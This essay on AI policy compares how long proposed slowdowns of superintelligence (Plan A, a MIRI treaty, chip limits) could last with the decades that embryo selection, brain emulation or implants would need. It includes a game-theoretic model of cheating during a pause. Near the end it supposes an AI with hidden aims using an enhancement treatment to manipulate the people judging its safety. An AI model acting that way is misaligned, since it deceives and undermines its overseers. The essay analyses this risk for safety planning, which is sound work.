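Parents using IVF can already use genetic scores to choose between embryos. In *Unnatural Selection*, Vesoulis describes Silicon Valley investors who are funding embryo startups and see genetically improved people as a possible answer to the dangers of AI. The startups aim mainly to prevent disease, but also to select for traits such as intelligence. Scientists dispute how well the scores work.

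Even a good score would add little to intelligence. If parents pick the best of several embryos, the average gain in IQ points is:

*i × 15 × √(R²/2)*

*R²* is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score predicts, and half of that variation lies between siblings. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. *i* is how far the best embryo's score is above the average, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos. Choosing the best of ten embryos with a score that predicted a tenth of the variation would add about 5 points. If half of the variation is genetic and the score captured all of it, the gain would be 11.5 points. Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations is 105 points above the mean.

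Getting near that target would take many rounds of selection or many edits to an embryo's genes. To fit several rounds into a few years, laboratories would have to make eggs and sperm from the cells of each batch of embryos. Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but not yet reliably in people. Edited embryos have already become children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered one gene in twin girls to protect them from HIV, and he later went to prison for it. Intelligence depends on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect, so raising it much would require far more edits than he made.

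Some people who work on enhancement are still optimistic. They think genetic engineering of embryos is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades, and that reproductive methods will probably be able to add three to six standard deviations in a single generation. They are mainly unsure whether the benefits keep adding up when one person has so many helpful genes.

Methods that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but they are less developed. A co-author of one proposal to raise adult intelligence by gene editing now calls it "very overly optimistic". He wrote in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that it would need big breakthroughs in editing genes and delivering the edits to the brain. Brain implants can help paralysed people control a computer, but this doesn't make them more intelligent. Supporters imagine an implant that lets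 an AI send the brain the signals that extra neurons would send. One of *AI 2040*'s authors doubts that implants will add three or four standard deviations of intelligence, and would probably have written a different scenario if that had seemed likely.

Brain emulation is limited mainly by a lack of data, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. Nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. Faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, might be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

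Mapping all the connections in a mouse brain, the next step up from a fly's, would cost billions of dollars. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that the imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. At the same cost and imaging time per neuron, checking it would cost at least $7 trillion, and the imaging would take 10,000 microscopes at least ten years.

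In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute says human emulation is "likely a few decades away". The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also puts emulation decades away, but it relies mainly on the 2025 report, which an Allen Institute scientist worked on. The estimates therefore agree partly because they come from the same small group of people.

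### When enhanced people could start work

A child conceived at the end of 2026 would be 24 at the end of 2051, and might then be starting research. A prodigy might start six years earlier, at 18. If stronger embryo methods were ready in 2040, the first children to benefit would start research in about 2065. They would then need time to solve the problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares think could take years or decades.

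The slowdown has to cover the gap between the year they finish and the year superintelligence would otherwise arrive:

*delay needed = year the method is ready + 25 + years of research − year superintelligence would otherwise arrive*

Suppose the research takes ten years, and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as it does in *AI 2040* if governments do nothing. Superintelligence would then have to be delayed by 31 years with the weak methods available today, or by 45 years with methods that are ready in 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2050, the delays fall to 11 and 25 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks the deadline is some decades away, and so needs much less from governments than someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

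Raising the ability of the whole population would take longer. One *AI 2040* author thinks that raising everyone's ability by three standard deviations would take at least about 40 years, because most parents would not use the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up and attitudes had changed. The same author thinks it very unlikely even within 60 years, and even if a global ban stopped AI for a century.

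### Plan A

Kokotajlo's goal of superintelligence around 2040 comes from this scenario, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Its authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, but they think governments can delay it until the world is ready. They call their recommended course Plan A:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They track down about 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side's inspectors can audit.
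2. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger AI under a limit on capability that both countries raise together.
3. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts. The AIs stay in heavily guarded data centres and work on alignment, along with problems such as curing disease.
4. In 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Development then continues to superintelligence.

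In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, argues against waiting much longer. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and the last of the START nuclear arms treaties expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might be able to start an intelligence explosion in secret after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, which inspectors could not reliably find. The risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic also builds up while the world waits. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

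The agreement would be too short for embryo methods. A child conceived in 2029, when it begins, would be about ten when it ends. Someone starting research in 2040 would need to have been conceived in 2015.

Neither Plan A nor Plan S, its authors' brief sketch of a full halt, includes human enhancement. When a reader asked why Plan S left it out, one of the authors replied that it seemed less important than other people think. The author's reasons were that better public debate, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe, could also prepare the world for superintelligence, and that enhanced people might race to build it. The author was also reluctant to raise such a controversial subject unless it was important. The reader answered that enhancement is exactly what people should use the extra time for.

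Plan A might leave room for enhancement after 2040. Alexander says that once aligned AIs control the most dangerous decisions, people should let them take until 2100 if they need that long to make superintelligence safe. A child conceived in 2029 would be about 70 by 2100. But governments would have to decide whether to trust those AIs long before she could help with that decision.

### Proposals for a longer halt

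In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would hold back superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could develop it safely. They accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that technology companies and investors would lose money, but they think racing would be worse. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also work at the institute, want people to use some of the time for human enhancement. Because the halt has no end date, it could last long enough for any kind of enhancement, but only if governments kept to it.

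"Paths and waystations in AI safety", a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses several intermediate goals that could make the rest of the safety problem easier, including enhanced human labour (which includes the work of brain emulations) and AI that can safely do alignment research. On this approach, a slowdown has to last only until one of the goals is within reach. On present forecasts, AI that can do alignment research will arrive decades before most kinds of enhanced people, though it may be harder to trust.

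Some participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* would rather restrict chips than algorithm research. One thinks heavy limits on the supply of computing power would in many cases cause a delay of 15 to 30 years, even if that research continued. Another proposed destroying the most advanced chip factories and their equipment. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and catch up. A ten-year agreement could therefore delay superintelligence by 20 to 30 years, which might be long enough for children conceived at the start to begin research.

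One of the scenario's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A, but worried about cheating. If the world had given up its computers, a secret project with 100,000 chips, too few to matter otherwise, might have a decisive advantage. The reply was that chips wear out after about five years and the project could not replace them, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would also be willing to bomb a secret data centre.

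Plan S, by contrast, lets chip factories expand slowly during the halt. A reader of *AI 2040* called this a mistake because, if the agreement broke down after several decades, the overhang could make takeoff so fast that the halt would have done more harm than good.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Growing computing power could also cause the agreement to break down. Gan shows this in a model of two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and either could cheat.

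If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. Because computing power doubles every six months in both countries, a follower that starts cheating after a year has more chips to use and catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The leader's advantage in capability looks the same throughout, but the later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond.

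To deter cheating, inspectors need a good enough chance of finding it before the cheat catches up. As that time shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive and therefore more expensive. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the time falls below:

*η / (C − R) × ln[(B − R) / (C − R)]*

- *C* is what a country gains if both keep the agreement (2.5 in the example).
- *R* is what it gains if both race (1.0).
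- *B* is what it gains if it cheats and the other country does not respond in time (3.2).
- *η* is the cost of inspections intensive enough to find cheating once a month on average (27).

These numbers give a minimum of 6.9 months, which the follower's catch-up time reaches 18.9 months into the pause. At the start of the pause, inspections with a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time are enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

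| Case | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Equal rivals, for whom a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
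| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The figure of 31.8 months depends on Gan's assumption that the pause is planned to last 36 months. After month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts, so the agreement survives to its planned end. If the pause had no planned end, Gan's equations imply that cooperation would stop being worthwhile soon after month 36, even with the cheaper monitoring, whereas Plan A's pause lasts 60 months.

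Plan A differs importantly from the example because it pauses at a much higher level of capability and its inspectors monitor nearly all the chips. Gan made up the values of *B*, *C* and *R*, and says there is no evidence for estimating the national stakes behind them. He counts being overtaken as a decisive defeat, even though the leader in his main example would still finish the takeoff first if it restarted on schedule. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and, in the main example, that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

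The example also assumes that governments see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they cooperate and a 40 percent chance if they race. With the risks from Gan's main takeoff scenario, where a race is far deadlier, cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to respond would not deter anyone. If an unrestrained takeoff carried only a 25 percent risk, cooperation would be worth so little that it would end within days. Gan notes that the example could also underestimate cooperation, for example because governments that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more reason to keep it.

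The general result is more reliable than the dates, because more computing power would help a party that cheats whatever the stakes. If computing power doubled every six months for 25 years, it would grow about a quadrillion-fold, and by Gan's equations the follower could catch up in about three seconds. Growth can't continue that fast for so long, but an agreement meant to last until today's embryos become researchers would have to prevent most of that growth. In the model, the time available to respond stops shrinking if computing power stops growing.

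### The lengths side by side

The table lists the slowdowns and the waits for enhancement together, roughly from shortest to longest. Each wait runs from late 2026 until enhanced people could start work, and doesn't include the time those people would then need to make AI safe.

| Period | Kind | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's extra time | Slowdown | 1 to 2 years |
| Gan's main example | Slowdown | 1.6 years |
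| Gan's example with monitoring at half the cost | Slowdown | 2.7 years |
| Plan A's pause, 2035 to 2040 | Slowdown | 5 years |
| Plan A's whole delay, 2030 to 2040 | Slowdown | 10 years |
| Strict limits on the supply of chips | Slowdown | 15 to 30 years |
| Embryo selection with today's methods | Enhancement | 25 years |
| Human brain emulation | Enhancement | A few decades |
| Stronger embryo methods, if ready in 10 to 20 years | Enhancement | 35 to 45 years |
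| Three standard deviations for the whole population | Enhancement | At least 40 years |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's halt | Slowdown | Until AI is safe, potentially decades |
| Useful brain implants or gene editing for adults | Enhancement | No reliable estimate |

No slowdown with a fixed end date lasts long enough for any form of enhancement whose timing has been estimated. Strict limits on chips might last until children selected with today's methods grew up, but selection would raise their IQs by only a few points on average. Waiting for the much larger gains that Benson-Tilsen wants would probably require a halt of 40 years or more.

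### Whether AI could speed up enhancement

Several readers of *AI 2040* objected that it left out what AI would do for other technologies. In the scenario, AIs match the best human experts by 2035, and they could work on delivering edited genes to the brain, on better implants and on brain emulation. If that work produced enhancement within a few years, even Plan A's pause might be long enough.

For embryo methods, AI would shorten only the first part of the wait, which is the time needed to develop the method. AI might make a strong method available in 2036 instead of 2046, but the first children born through it would still not start doing research until about 2061. AI would have to produce a method that worked on adults, or an emulation, for enhancement to fit into Plan A.

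Emulation could benefit a lot from AI. In the Wellcome Trust's estimate for the mouse, human checking makes up at least 96 percent of the cost. AI that did this work cheaply and accurately would cut the total from billions of dollars to a few hundred million. The microscopes would still need five years, though a richer world could shorten this by running more of them in parallel. Plan A projects economic growth of more than 10 percent a year, and at times more than 100 percent, so money might not be the main limit. Researchers would also have to record living brains in far more detail than anyone can now, which requires new instruments as well as ideas.

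Treatments for adults would need years of clinical trials. A treatment could raise test scores quickly but change someone's personality slowly. The author who defended leaving enhancement out of Plan S imagined implants that drove people slightly insane. In that scenario, a million people might already be using the unsafe implants to build superintelligence in their basements while scientists worked on a safer version.

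If AIs in Plan A took two years from 2035 to invent a treatment and trials took another two, the enhanced adults would have one year left to work on alignment before 2040. Governments could extend the pause only if their agreement held for longer.

People would also have to trust the AIs that designed the treatment. An AI with hidden aims could use the treatment to influence the minds of the people meant to judge whether the AI was safe. Researchers might find a gene edit or an implant easier to check than a design for superintelligence, since they could test it on animals and then on a few volunteers. But if they could trust the AIs with this work, they might also be able to trust them with much of the alignment research, which would leave less for the enhanced people to do.

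A long halt would provide the decades that enhancement needs, but it would hold AI below the level at which it could speed up enhancement the most. Narrow systems might provide some of the help without much of the danger. AlphaFold, for example, can help biologists but can't plan an attack or write a better AI. A treaty that allowed narrow systems but banned general ones would need a clear rule for telling them apart.
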